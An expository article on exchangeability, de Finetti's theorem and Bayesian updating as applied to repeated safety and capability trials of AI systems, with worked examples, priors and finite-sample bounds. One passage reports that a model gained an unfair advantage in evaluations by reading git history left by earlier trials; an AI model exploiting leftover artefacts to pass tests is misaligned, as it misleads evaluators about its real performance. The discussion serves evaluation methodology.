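# Exchangeability and de Finetti representations for repeated trials of an AI system

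## What does it mean to call repeated trials of an AI system exchangeable?

A sequence of trials is exchangeable when reordering the outcomes does not change their joint probability. The logician William Ernest Johnson introduced the idea in 1924. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti then made it a foundation of Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of data. *Foresight* (1992), the English version of de Finetti's 1937 French essay, replaces "équivalent" with "exchangeable", a term that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet had proposed.

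People who test AI systems rely on this idea, mostly without naming it. Suppose an evaluator sends a language model the same harmful request 200 times, finds that the model complies in 6 of the runs, and reports a rate of 3 per cent. The report omits the order of the results, which loses nothing if the order carried no information. If all 6 compliant runs were among the last 10, many readers would want to know, which means they doubt that the trials were exchangeable.

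### The parts of a trial

A trial is one run of the system under stated conditions. It scores 1 if the behaviour under test, called the violation, occurs and 0 if it does not. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, write the system as a random function π of the prompt x. The same prompt can lead to different outputs y, with probabilities p(y|x), and a judge gives each output a label b(y), either 0 or 1. This notation summarises several components of the setup, and "the same conditions" means that the evaluator has kept all of them the same.

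The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. They stay fixed in an ordinary evaluation, so the model is the same in every trial and learns nothing between trials. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any standing instructions from the developer.

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature controls how much the draws vary. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. Kher and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold about 90 per cent of the probability. Reusing a random seed, the number that starts the software's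 random-number generator, should in principle reproduce the earlier output and so add no new evidence.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. A trial of an agent also involves the tools, their environment, and the program that passes instructions and results back and forth, which developers call a harness or scaffold. In Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Evaluators cannot always keep the environment the same across trials. GAIA, one of the four benchmarks that Kher and colleagues used, has agents answer factual questions with live web searches, so the search results may differ between two runs of the same question.

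The last component is the grader, which may be a few lines of code, a person or another language model. The result depends on what the grader checks. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and Anthropic counts the state of the database as the outcome. Grading can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95 per cent after repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive scaffold. If the grader is itself a language model with random outputs, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the system alone, as Kher and colleagues point out.

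### Probability as degree of belief

The word "probability" now has two meanings. The probabilities with which the sampling software draws tokens are facts about a computation. The evaluator's probability that the next trial will bring a violation is a degree of belief that depends on what the evaluator knows. De Finetti's slogan for the view that probability is a degree of belief was "Probability does not exist". Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, takes this to mean that a probability reflects a person's beliefs about reality and is not a property of reality itself.

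To use a belief in a calculation, we have to express it as a number, and the classic way to do this is with a bet. In the procedure Gillies describes in *The subjective theory*, Mr B names a number q for some event, called his betting quotient. Ms A, a psychologist, then picks a stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays her qS and receives S if the event happens. Because he doesn't know which side of the bet he will be on when he names q, he has no reason to overstate or understate it, so q measures how strongly he expects the event.

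Suppose an evaluator's betting quotients are 0.3 for "the next trial is a violation" and 0.8 for "it is not". An opponent who sets a stake of £1 on each collects £1.10 from the evaluator and pays back £1, so the evaluator loses £0.10 whatever the model does. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and betting quotients that rule it out are coherent. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and de Finetti in Italy independently reached the result that betting quotients are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms of probability.

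Two evaluators with the same transcripts can hold different probabilities and both be coherent, though one may predict better than the other. De Finetti had his students quote odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football, nearly always won. De Finetti also accepted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he used them because they make the calculations possible. The exact figures below are the same kind of simplification.

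### The definition

Write X₁ for the score of the first trial, X₂ for the second, and so on up to Xₙ. The trials are exchangeable, for a given person, if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

for every string of zeros and ones x₁, …, xₙ and every permutation σ, that is, every way of rearranging the positions 1 to n. An unending sequence is exchangeable if the condition holds for each finite part of it.

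Three trials have eight possible records. Exchangeability requires the evaluator to give equal probabilities to the three records with two violations (110, 101 and 011). It also requires equal probabilities for the three with one violation (100, 010 and 001). It places no constraint on 000 and 111, which have no other orderings, and it does not determine how probable two violations are compared with one. An evaluator who expects a violation nearly every time and one who expects hardly any can both judge the trials exchangeable.

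Without exchangeability, describing a person's beliefs about n trials takes 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, one for each possible record, less one because they must add up to 1. Poirier shows that exchangeability reduces this to n. Let q₁ be the probability that the first trial is a violation, q₂ the probability that the first two both are, and q₃ the probability that the first three all are. Then P(110) = q₂ − q₃, because the only records that begin with 11 are 110 and 111. Similar subtractions give P(100) = q₁ − 2q₂ + q₃ and P(000) = 1 − 3q₁ + 3q₂ − q₃. Exchangeability therefore reduces the count from seven to three for three trials, and from 1,048,575 to twenty for twenty trials.

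### Independence and identical distribution

Statistics courses usually start from a stronger assumption, that trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that each trial, taken alone, has the same probability of a violation. Independent means that the outcomes of some trials don't change the probabilities for the others. Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d. but stronger than identical distribution alone. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same product. Every exchangeable sequence is identically distributed. With two trials, for example, P(X₁ = 1) is P(10) + P(11) and P(X₂ = 1) is P(01) + P(11), and these are equal because exchangeability makes P(10) equal to P(01). The converses of both statements are false.

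Three evaluators can illustrate this. Each of them gives a probability of 0.3 to a violation in any single trial.

- Evaluator A is certain that the system violates at a rate of 0.3 and that the trials are independent.
- Evaluator B thinks that the rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, finds the two equally likely, and would treat the trials as independent if told which it was.
- Evaluator C suspects that each trial tends to repeat the one just before it, and gives a violation probability 0.65 after a violation and 0.15 after a clean trial.

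| Record | A: i.i.d., rate known | B: exchangeable, rate unknown | C: identically distributed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| 010 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| 001 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| 110 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 101 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| 011 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 111 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.127 |

C's beliefs fail the test because C finds the record 110 more than four times as probable as 101, although both contain the same number of violations. A and B both pass, but only B learns from the results. After a violation on the first trial, A's probability of a violation on the second is still 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 after fifty violations in a row. B's probability rises to P(11)/P(1) = 0.13/0.30, or about 0.43, because the violation makes the higher rate more credible to B, and another violation is more likely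 at that rate. After a clean first trial, B's probability falls to about 0.24.

So if trials are independent with a known rate, the results of earlier trials don't change the probability of the next one. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give this as the reason Bayesians do not assume independence even for plain random sampling. An evaluator who runs a system many times to learn how it behaves is in B's position. De Finetti's theorem generalizes B's two candidate rates to cover every infinite exchangeable sequence.

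The difference also affects figures that engineers use. Anthropic describes a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials. In its example, an agent with a 75 per cent success rate per trial has a probability of 0.75³, about 42 per cent, of succeeding in three out of three trials. This multiplication is correct for someone who knows the rate. An evaluator might instead think it equally likely that the agent always succeeds and that it succeeds half the time. This evaluator also expects success in any one trial with probability 0.75, but should give three successes in a row a probability of (1 + 0.5³)/2, about 56 per cent. When the rate is uncertain, cubing its average would give the wrong figure to a buyer who needs the agent to work every time.

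The first trial need not affect the second for B's table to show dependence between them. The model's weights are frozen, its context is empty, and nothing from trial 1 reaches trial 2. The evaluator's information is what changes. Fortini and Petrone place the dependence in the probability assessment, where each observation is informative about the others, and illustrate it with an urn of white and black balls in unknown proportion. A person who draws balls with replacement and regards their order as uninformative assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes that a lottery picked the urn's composition before the draws. No such lottery took place, since the composition was already fixed but unknown to the person. Similarly, nobody picks a rate of 0.1 or 0.5 for B's system before testing starts. If A is a developer who has already run the system a million times and B is an outsider,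 A may reasonably treat the trials as independent while B reasonably treats the same trials as dependent.

Anthropic warns that trials can fail together when they share a machine that is short of memory, and are then not independent. An evaluator who doesn't know which trials the shortage would affect might still consider every order of the results equally probable. Causal influence between trials therefore doesn't rule out exchangeability, although it is often a good reason to doubt it.

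### Two ordinary tests

In one case study, Kher and colleagues gave harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench collection to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and sampled repeated answers to each. An evaluator could run repeated trials of one such prompt, counting any answer that fails to refuse as a violation. Each trial would start with a cleared context and a fresh seed, with the same weights, temperature and grader. Most evaluators would have no reason to think violations in trials 3 and 17 more or less probable than violations in trials 8 and 40, so exchangeability looks like the natural judgement here.

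Suppose an office agent works through forty tasks for the same employer and keeps a file of notes from one task to the next. A violation is an email that sends confidential material outside the company. In the fifth task, the agent can read its notes from the first four, including how it got around an obstacle. Something similar has happened by accident. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of saved changes to a code project) that earlier trials had left behind. An evaluator may well consider a record with the office agent's violations bunched at the end more probable than one with the same number bunched at the start, or the reverse. In either case, the evaluator does not regard the trials as exchangeable.

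## How does exchangeability let past trials inform the next one?

If an evaluator judges an infinite series of trials exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that they must reason as if every trial had the same unknown probability of a violation and the trials were independent once that probability was known. Past trials inform the next one because they are evidence about that probability.

De Finetti presented the result in 1928 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna, according to *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021). He published the version for sequences of zeros and ones in 1931 and extended it to sequences of real numbers in 1937, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). The 1931 version is enough for trials with binary outcomes.

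### The theorem

Let X₁, X₂, … be an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every record x₁, …, xₙ with s violations,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ).

The latent parameter θ (theta) is a possible rate of violations. Someone who knows that the rate is θ and treats the trials as independent would give the record probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), with one factor of θ for each violation and one factor of 1 − θ for each clean trial. The mixing distribution μ describes how the evaluator's belief is spread over the possible rates. The integral averages this probability over all rates, weighted by μ.

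When μ covers only a few rates, the integral is an ordinary sum. Evaluator B thought rates of 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely, so B's μ puts weight ½ on each. B's probability for the record 110 is therefore ½ × (0.1² × 0.9) + ½ × (0.5² × 0.5), or 0.067, the figure B gave each of the three records with two violations. The formula depends on the number of violations but not on their positions, so any such average is exchangeable. The theorem states the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this form.

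A classical statistician would assume independent draws from an unknown distribution. A Bayesian adds a prior, which is a probability distribution over what is unknown. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) describes the Bayesian's assumption as "logically equivalent" to exchangeability. An evaluator who starts from a prior over rates therefore makes the same assumption as one who starts by treating the order of trials as irrelevant, and μ is the prior in both cases.

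The theorem also connects θ with frequencies. In Fortini and Petrone's version, the share of violations among the first n trials converges with probability 1 as n grows, and μ is the evaluator's probability distribution for the limit. So θ is the share of violations in an endless run of trials, although this leaves open what θ corresponds to in a trained model.

### Drawing from an ever larger urn

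*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) sketches a proof that uses little more than counting and follows a 1980 argument by the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman.

Suppose that the n trials are the beginning of a longer series of N trials, and that K of the N are violations. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the K violations among the N positions equally probable. Looking at the first n trials is then like drawing n balls, without putting any back, from an urn that holds N balls, K of them marked as violations. The probability of one particular record with s violations, given K, is

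C(N − n, K − s) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K positions out of N. The denominator counts all the arrangements, and the numerator counts those that begin with the record in question. Since the evaluator doesn't know K, the probability of the record is the average of this fraction over all values of K, weighted by how probable the evaluator finds each value.

This is exact for every N. As N grows, each draw changes the mix of the remaining balls less. If 30 per cent of the balls are violations, the probability that the first two draws are both violations is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 0.067, with 10 balls. It is about 0.088 with 100 balls and about 0.0898 with 1,000. The limit is 0.3², or 0.09, the value for independent draws at a rate of 0.3. In general, the fraction approaches θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), where θ is the limit of K/N. The evaluator's probabilities for K/N approach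 the distribution μ, and the sum over K becomes the integral in the theorem.

Besides exchangeability, the argument requires that the series can be arbitrarily long and that its length doesn't affect the probabilities for the first n trials. The formula can fail for a fixed, finite set of trials.

*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) instead uses the moments of μ, which are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. The square of the share of violations in N trials is a sum of N² products XᵢXⱼ, divided by N². In N of these products i equals j, and their contribution vanishes as N grows. By exchangeability, all the others have the same expected value, the probability that the first two trials are both violations. So this probability is the average of θ². Likewise, the average of θᵏ is the probability that the first k trials are all violations.

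For three trials, these are the numbers q₁, q₂ and q₃ from Poirier's count. The moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 fully determine it, so there is only one μ. An evaluator who can give the probability of an unbroken run of violations for every length has therefore specified a prior, even if they have never thought about rates.

### From a record to a prediction

The predictive probability of a violation in the next trial is the probability of the record followed by a violation, divided by the probability of the record. The theorem supplies both:

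P(Xₙ₊₁ = 1 | record) = ∫ θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ) / ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ).

The evaluator can do the same calculation in two steps. First, the evaluator multiplies the weight of each rate by θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), the probability of the record at that rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the rescaled weights form the posterior distribution. Second, the evaluator averages θ under the posterior to get the prediction. After one violation, B's weights of ½ and ½ become 1/6 for the rate 0.1 and 5/6 for the rate 0.5, because a violation is five times as probable at the higher rate. The average is 0.1/6 + 5 × 0.5/6, or about 0.43, which matches B's earlier figure.

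Textbooks usually derive Bayes' rule for an unknown chance differently. According to Schwarz, they combine Bayes' theorem with two assumptions. The first is that the outcomes are independent given the chance. The second is that someone who knew the chance of an outcome would believe in the outcome to exactly that degree. Schwarz finds it mysterious why these assumptions should hold if a chance is a basic fact about the world, separate from the outcomes. Almost any run of outcomes is compatible with almost any chance, so it is unclear why outcomes should be a guide to the chance. On de Finetti's account, the two assumptions need no separate defence, because both are contained in the product θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), which follows from exchangeability. An evaluator who thinks the order of the trials is uninformative, and can imagine them continuing without end, is already committed to learning by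 Bayes' rule.

### Beta priors

The integrals are easy to compute when the prior is a Beta distribution. The Beta(a, b) density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), where a and b are positive. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, whose density is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally credible.

Multiplying this density by θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) gives θ^(a+s−1) (1 − θ)^(b+n−s−1). That is again a Beta density, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the predictive probability of a violation is

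(a + s) / (a + b + n).

In effect, the evaluator adds the real trials to *a* imaginary violations and *b* imaginary clean trials. Under a uniform prior, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

The language model complied in 6 of 200 runs, a rate of 3 per cent. A uniform prior gives a probability of 7/202, or 3.5 per cent, that it will comply in the next run. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which an evaluator might hold after seeing similar models comply about once in a hundred runs, gives 7/300, or 2.3 per cent. A Beta(50, 50) prior gives 56/300, almost 19 per cent, because it counts as 100 imaginary trials with a rate of one half, and these make up a third of the total. The larger a + b is, the more real runs it takes to change the evaluator's prediction by a given amount.

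Beta priors are convenient, but choosing one is a substantive assumption. Fortini and Petrone report a theorem by Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that the prior must be a Beta distribution if the prediction is a linear function of the observed share of violations for every n. B's prediction is not linear in this way, nor is the prediction of an evaluator who suspects that the true rate is exactly 0.

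One can also start with the prediction rule and never mention θ. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions under which such a rule describes exchangeable trials. The prediction must depend only on how many times each outcome has occurred, and a violation followed by a clean trial must always be as probable as a clean trial followed by a violation. The Beta rule meets both conditions, but some rules meet only the first. Suppose the first trial has a violation probability of 0.5, and the second has 0.9 after a violation and 0.5 after a clean trial. Then the record 10 has probability 0.05 and the record 01 has probability 0.25, so the order matters.

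Fortini and Petrone state that, for every exchangeable sequence, predictions and observed frequencies converge with probability 1 as the record grows. However, that probability is the evaluator's own, so the result does not cover records that the evaluator had ruled out from the start. B allows only the rates 0.1 and 0.5. If 90 of 300 trials are violations, B's odds in favour of 0.5 rise to about two billion to one, and B predicts violations at a rate of 0.5 while observing them at a rate of 0.3. More trials at the same observed rate would only make B more certain of 0.5. A Beta prior avoids this problem because it gives some weight to every interval of rates.

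### The correlation between two trials

How much one trial reveals about another depends on how unsure the evaluator is about θ. Let m be the mean of θ under the prior and Var(θ) its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The probability that two trials are both violations is the average of θ², so their covariance is

E(X₁X₂) − E(X₁)E(X₂) = E(θ²) − m² = Var(θ).

A single trial is a violation with probability m, which gives it a variance of m(1 − m). The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance:

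ρ = Var(θ) / (m(1 − m)).

The uniform prior has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/12, so the correlation is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3. For B, the correlation is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. A is certain of the rate, so the variance of θ and the correlation are both 0.

The correlation ρ determines how far a single outcome shifts the next prediction. After a violation, the predictive probability rises from m to m + ρ(1 − m), a fraction ρ of the distance to 1. After a clean trial, it falls to m(1 − ρ), the same fraction of the distance to 0. Under the uniform prior, one violation raises the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way to 1. If ρ is 0, as it is for A, the prediction never changes.

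The correlation between trials in an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negative, because the covariance between any two trials equals the variance of the unknown violation rate. An evaluator who thinks that one violation makes the next less likely, perhaps because an operator tightens the system's instructions after each incident, therefore cannot treat the trials as part of such a sequence.

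The same formulas apply after any number of trials, with the posterior in place of the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1) at the start and 1/(a + b + n + 1) after n trials. Each new result therefore gets less weight in updating the prediction than earlier results did when they arrived. Under a uniform prior, the correlation falls from 1/3 to 1/303 over the first 300 trials.

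### Three hundred trials without a violation

Safety tests often end with no violations, and the prior matters most in those cases. Suppose an evaluator has run 300 trials of a system without a violation.

Under a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), and the next trial has a probability of 1/302 of being a violation, about 0.0033. For the probability that another 300 trials will all be clean, we multiply the predictive probabilities of a clean result, updating after each trial:

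301/302 × 302/303 × … × 600/601 = 301/601.

All the numbers in between cancel, and the result is about 0.50. After 300 successes in 300 trials, this evaluator gives only about even odds to another 300 successes in a row. Raising 301/302 to the power of 300 would give 0.37, but that makes the same mistake as cubing an agent's average success rate.

Low rates of violation are hard to distinguish from zero, so the figure of 0.50 is less pessimistic than it may look. At a rate of 0.003, a system completes 300 trials without a violation about 41 per cent of the time. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence against that rate, and a system with that rate would probably have at least one violation in the next 300 trials.

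Now suppose that the evaluator had thought there was an even chance that the system never commits this violation. Perhaps the developer has installed a filter that either blocks the behaviour completely or doesn't work. Half of the prior then sits on θ = 0, and the other half is spread uniformly from 0 to 1. A system with θ = 0 is certain to produce 300 clean trials, whereas the uniform half gives such a record a probability of only 1/301. After the test, the probability that θ = 0 has risen from 1/2 to 301/302. The probability of a violation in the next trial is 1/302², or about 1 in 91,000. The probability that another 300 trials will all be clean is

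(1 + 1/601) / (1 + 1/301) ≈ 0.998.

More clean trials would not settle the disagreement between these two evaluators. After n clean trials, the evaluator with the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next n will also be clean, which approaches one half as n grows. The other evaluator's probability approaches 1. A single violation would settle the disagreement, because it would rule out θ = 0 and leave both evaluators with the same posterior. If it came in trial 301, both would give trial 302 a violation probability of 2/303. For the evaluator who had put half the prior on zero, that is about 600 times the probability predicted for trial 301.

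The table adds three more priors. The first column of figures gives the probability of a violation before any testing, and the other two apply after 300 clean trials.

| Prior over θ | Violation in the first trial | Violation in trial 301 | Another 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that θ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.57 |
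| Beta(½, ½), with more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.71 |
| Half on θ = 0, half uniform | 0.25 | 0.000011 | 0.998 |

All five priors are exchangeable, and all five evaluators have seen the same record. Under exchangeability, they use the count of violations and ignore the order, but how much they learn from the count depends on μ. The evaluator who is certain that θ = 0.01 learns nothing. The uniform and Beta(1, 99) priors give violation probabilities that differ fiftyfold before testing but are close after 300 trials. The evaluators still disagree about whether θ might be exactly 0, and that belief has to rest on something other than the record, such as knowledge of how the filter works.

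### A uniform prior applied to 192,000 runs

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies this kind of updating to repeated runs of language models. It scores correct answers rather than violations, but the mathematics is the same.

The method also covers outcomes with more than two categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories. The uniform version adds one imaginary result to each category. If 80 trials of a question give 60 correct answers, 15 partly correct answers and 5 refusals, the estimated probabilities are 61/83, 16/83 and 6/83. With two categories, this reduces to Laplace's rule. Each question has its own set of probabilities, and the model's score is an average over the questions.

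Hariri and colleagues argue that Pass@k, a common measure of the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, gives unstable rankings when there are few trials. To compare the methods, they ran 20 model configurations on four sets of 30 problems from mathematics competitions. Each configuration attempted each problem 80 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with 80 fixed random seeds. The 192,000 runs took 7,445 hours on graphics processors.

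They then measured how many trials a ranking takes to match the one from all 80 trials and stay that way. For 11 of the configurations, the Bayesian score took 44.2 trials on average on HMMT competition problems, against 69.5 for the best version of Pass@k. On the BrUMO problems, the Bayesian score took 27.1 and Pass@k took 48.5. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 trials.

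Hariri and colleagues prove that, under a uniform prior, their score ranks models in exactly the same order as the plain average of correct answers, so the prior does not explain the faster convergence. In the binary case, a model with average accuracy a over N trials gets the score (1 + Na)/(2 + N), which pulls every model towards one half without changing the order. The comparison is therefore between averages and Pass@k, and it somewhat favours averages because the reference ranking is the ranking by average over all 80 trials. Averages also reached the correct ranking sooner in a simulation with biased coins, which is a fairer test because the researchers set the true success rates themselves.

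The Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty. Two of the simulated models had true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213 over 30 questions. After 80 trials per question, the score ranked them correctly 83.7 per cent of the time, and it took 199 trials to reach about 95 per cent. For the real models, Hariri and colleagues gave adjacent models the same rank when the data could not separate them with 95 per cent confidence. On the 2025 AIME problems, this reduced the number of distinct ranks from 20 to 11.

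They also tested informative priors, in a simulation where an update slightly changed the success rates of each of eight models. Results from the old version served as the prior for the new one, with each old trial counting as much as a new one. With up to four old trials per question, the ranking of the updated models was at first more accurate than under a uniform prior, which caught up after about five new trials. With eight or sixteen, the old results helped at the start but later made the ranking less accurate than under a uniform prior. An evaluator testing a new version of a system must likewise decide how many imaginary trials the previous version's record is worth.

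Another way to obtain a prior is to estimate it from other questions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to the spread of success rates across 1,400 training questions. It then predicts repeated success over 5 and 10 attempts on 1,387 different questions by averaging over that distribution, instead of inserting a single estimated rate into the formula for independent trials. This prior is based on data, but using it for a new question assumes that the question resembles the old ones.

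Hariri and colleagues warn that their method could be misused by cherry-picking priors, and they ask anyone who chooses their own prior to document it. For example, after the 300 clean trials, a developer who reported a 99.8 per cent chance of another clean run without mentioning that the prior put half its probability on a failure rate of zero would be presenting an assumption as a test result.

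## Does the theorem still hold when the set of trials is finite?

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite exchangeable sequences, and a finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent trials. The mixture representation is exact if the finite sequence could be the start of an infinite exchangeable one, and approximate if it is a small part of a longer exchangeable one.

### Two balls in an urn

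An urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without replacement. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the records 10 and 01 each have probability ½, while 11 and 00 have probability 0. The draws are exchangeable because reordering them only swaps 10 and 01, which are equally probable.

Suppose some mixing distribution μ reproduced these probabilities. The probabilities of 11 and 00 would then be the averages of θ² and (1 − θ)² under μ. The first average is 0 only if μ puts all its weight on θ = 0, and the second only if μ puts all its weight on θ = 1. Both can't be true, so no such μ exists. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) credits the example to Diaconis.

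Two independent draws at rate θ differ in colour with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is never more than ½. Every mixture of such draws therefore gives differing colours a probability of at most ½, whereas the two draws from the urn always differ.

The formula works again if the weights can be negative. For example, θ = ½ can have weight 2, and θ = 0 and θ = 1 can each have weight −½. The weights add up to 1, the record 11 has probability 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, and the record 10 has probability 2 × ¼ = ½. According to *Finite partially exchangeable laws are signed mixtures of product laws* (Leonetti, 2016), Kerns and Székely proved that every finite exchangeable sequence can be represented by a signed mixture of this kind. A signed mixture can be used to calculate probabilities, but it isn't a prior, because nobody can have a credence of −½ in a rate.

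### Extendibility

Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, calls a finite exchangeable sequence extendible if it is the initial segment of a longer exchangeable sequence, and infinitely extendible if the longer sequence is infinite. An evaluator's beliefs about n trials come from a prior over θ exactly when they are infinitely extendible. De Finetti's theorem supplies the prior when the beliefs extend infinitely. Conversely, an evaluator who starts with a prior can extend the sequence indefinitely by adding trials with the same unknown rate θ.

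The two draws from the urn cannot be extended to an exchangeable sequence of three. In such a sequence, every pair of draws would have the same joint distribution as the original pair, which never match, so no two of the three draws could match. But with only two colours, at least two of any three draws must match.

A negative correlation between trials limits how long an exchangeable sequence can be. If each of n exchangeable trials has variance v and each pair has covariance c, their sum has variance nv + n(n − 1)c. A variance cannot be negative, so the correlation c/v is at least −1/(n − 1). The two draws have a correlation of −1, so their sequence cannot extend beyond two trials. With a correlation of −0.01, a sequence can have at most 101 trials. The lower bound approaches 0 as n grows, so trials in an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated.

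For more than two trials, a correlation of 0 or more does not guarantee that a prior exists. Leonetti gives a full test for binary sequences of any length, which for three trials consists of two inequalities. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of one particular record with 0, 1, 2 and 3 violations. A prior exists exactly when p₁² ≤ p₀p₂ and p₂² ≤ p₁p₃. Evaluator B started from a prior, so its values of 0.427, 0.103, 0.067 and 0.063 must satisfy both inequalities, and they do.

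A short list of trials can still have a de Finetti representation. An evaluator who finds every total from 0 to 100 violations in 100 trials equally probable has the same beliefs as someone with a uniform prior over θ, and those beliefs can be extended to any number of further trials. The representation can fail when the evaluator knows too much about the total. Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) mixes 50 harmful requests with 50 harmless ones in random order, and counts a violation whenever a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A model that refuses everything will commit exactly 50 violations. An evaluator who knows this, and sees only the scores, gives the first trial a violation probability of 0.5. After ten violations in a row, the probability for the next trial has fallen to 40/90, or about 0.44. Under any prior over θ, a violation never makes the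 next one less probable, so no prior matches this evaluator's beliefs.

De Finetti also had an exact result for finite sequences. Di Cecco explains that every finite exchangeable sequence with finitely many possible outcomes is a mixture of draws without replacement, and that de Finetti derived the infinite theorem from this result by taking the limit. A distribution over K, the number of violations among the n trials, always exists, even when a distribution over θ does not.

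### The size of the error

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman bounded how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from a mixture of independent trials. If k trials, each with c possible outcomes, belong to an exchangeable sequence of n trials, then the evaluator's probabilities for the k trials are within 2ck/n of some mixture of independent trials. Gavalakis and colleagues define this distance as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For binary trials c is 2, so the distance is at most 4k/n and the two probabilities of any event differ by at most 2k/n.

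A second bound, k(k − 1)/n, does not depend on the number of outcomes. Gavalakis and colleagues print half this value, but the two-ball urn confirms the constant in the 1980 abstract. With k = n = 2, the bound is 1. The true distance is also 1, because the urn always gives different colours, while the best mixture gives them with probability ½, so half the bound would be too small.

Like the derivation of the infinite theorem, the proof starts with draws without replacement from an urn of n balls, K of them marked. Returning each ball before the next draw would make the draws independent, each with probability K/n of producing a marked ball. Averaging over K then gives a mixture of independent trials whose mixing distribution is the evaluator's distribution for K/n. The mixture's error is at most the largest difference, over all values of K, between the distributions of draws with and without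 replacement.

For the first 10 trials of an exchangeable series of 1,000, the first bound allows an error of up to 2 × 10/1,000, or 2 percentage points, in the probability of any event. The actual error can be much smaller. If 300 of the 1,000 trials are violations, the probability that the first 10 include none is 700/1,000 × 699/999 × … × 691/991, or about 0.0277. For independent trials with a violation rate of 0.3, it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.0282, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points.

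Gavalakis and colleagues also give a tighter bound using relative entropy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For binary trials, the relative entropy is at most k(k − 1)/(2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)). A standard inequality converts this into a maximum error of about 0.5 points in the example. When k is small compared with n, the new error bound is roughly a quarter of the old one. Examples in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* show that no general bound can shrink faster than k/n, so only the constant can improve.

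For a test of 300 trials, the first bound guarantees an error of at most 1 point if the trials belong to an exchangeable series of at least 60,000. The tighter bound guarantees the same with a series of about 15,100. If the series is infinite, the error is zero.

### Prompts that can be rerun and benchmarks that run out

Rerunning one prompt with a cleared context and a fresh seed uses nothing up, so run 10,001 takes place under the same conditions as run 1. Budgets limit the number of runs, but the test itself sets no limit, so an infinite sequence is a natural idealisation.

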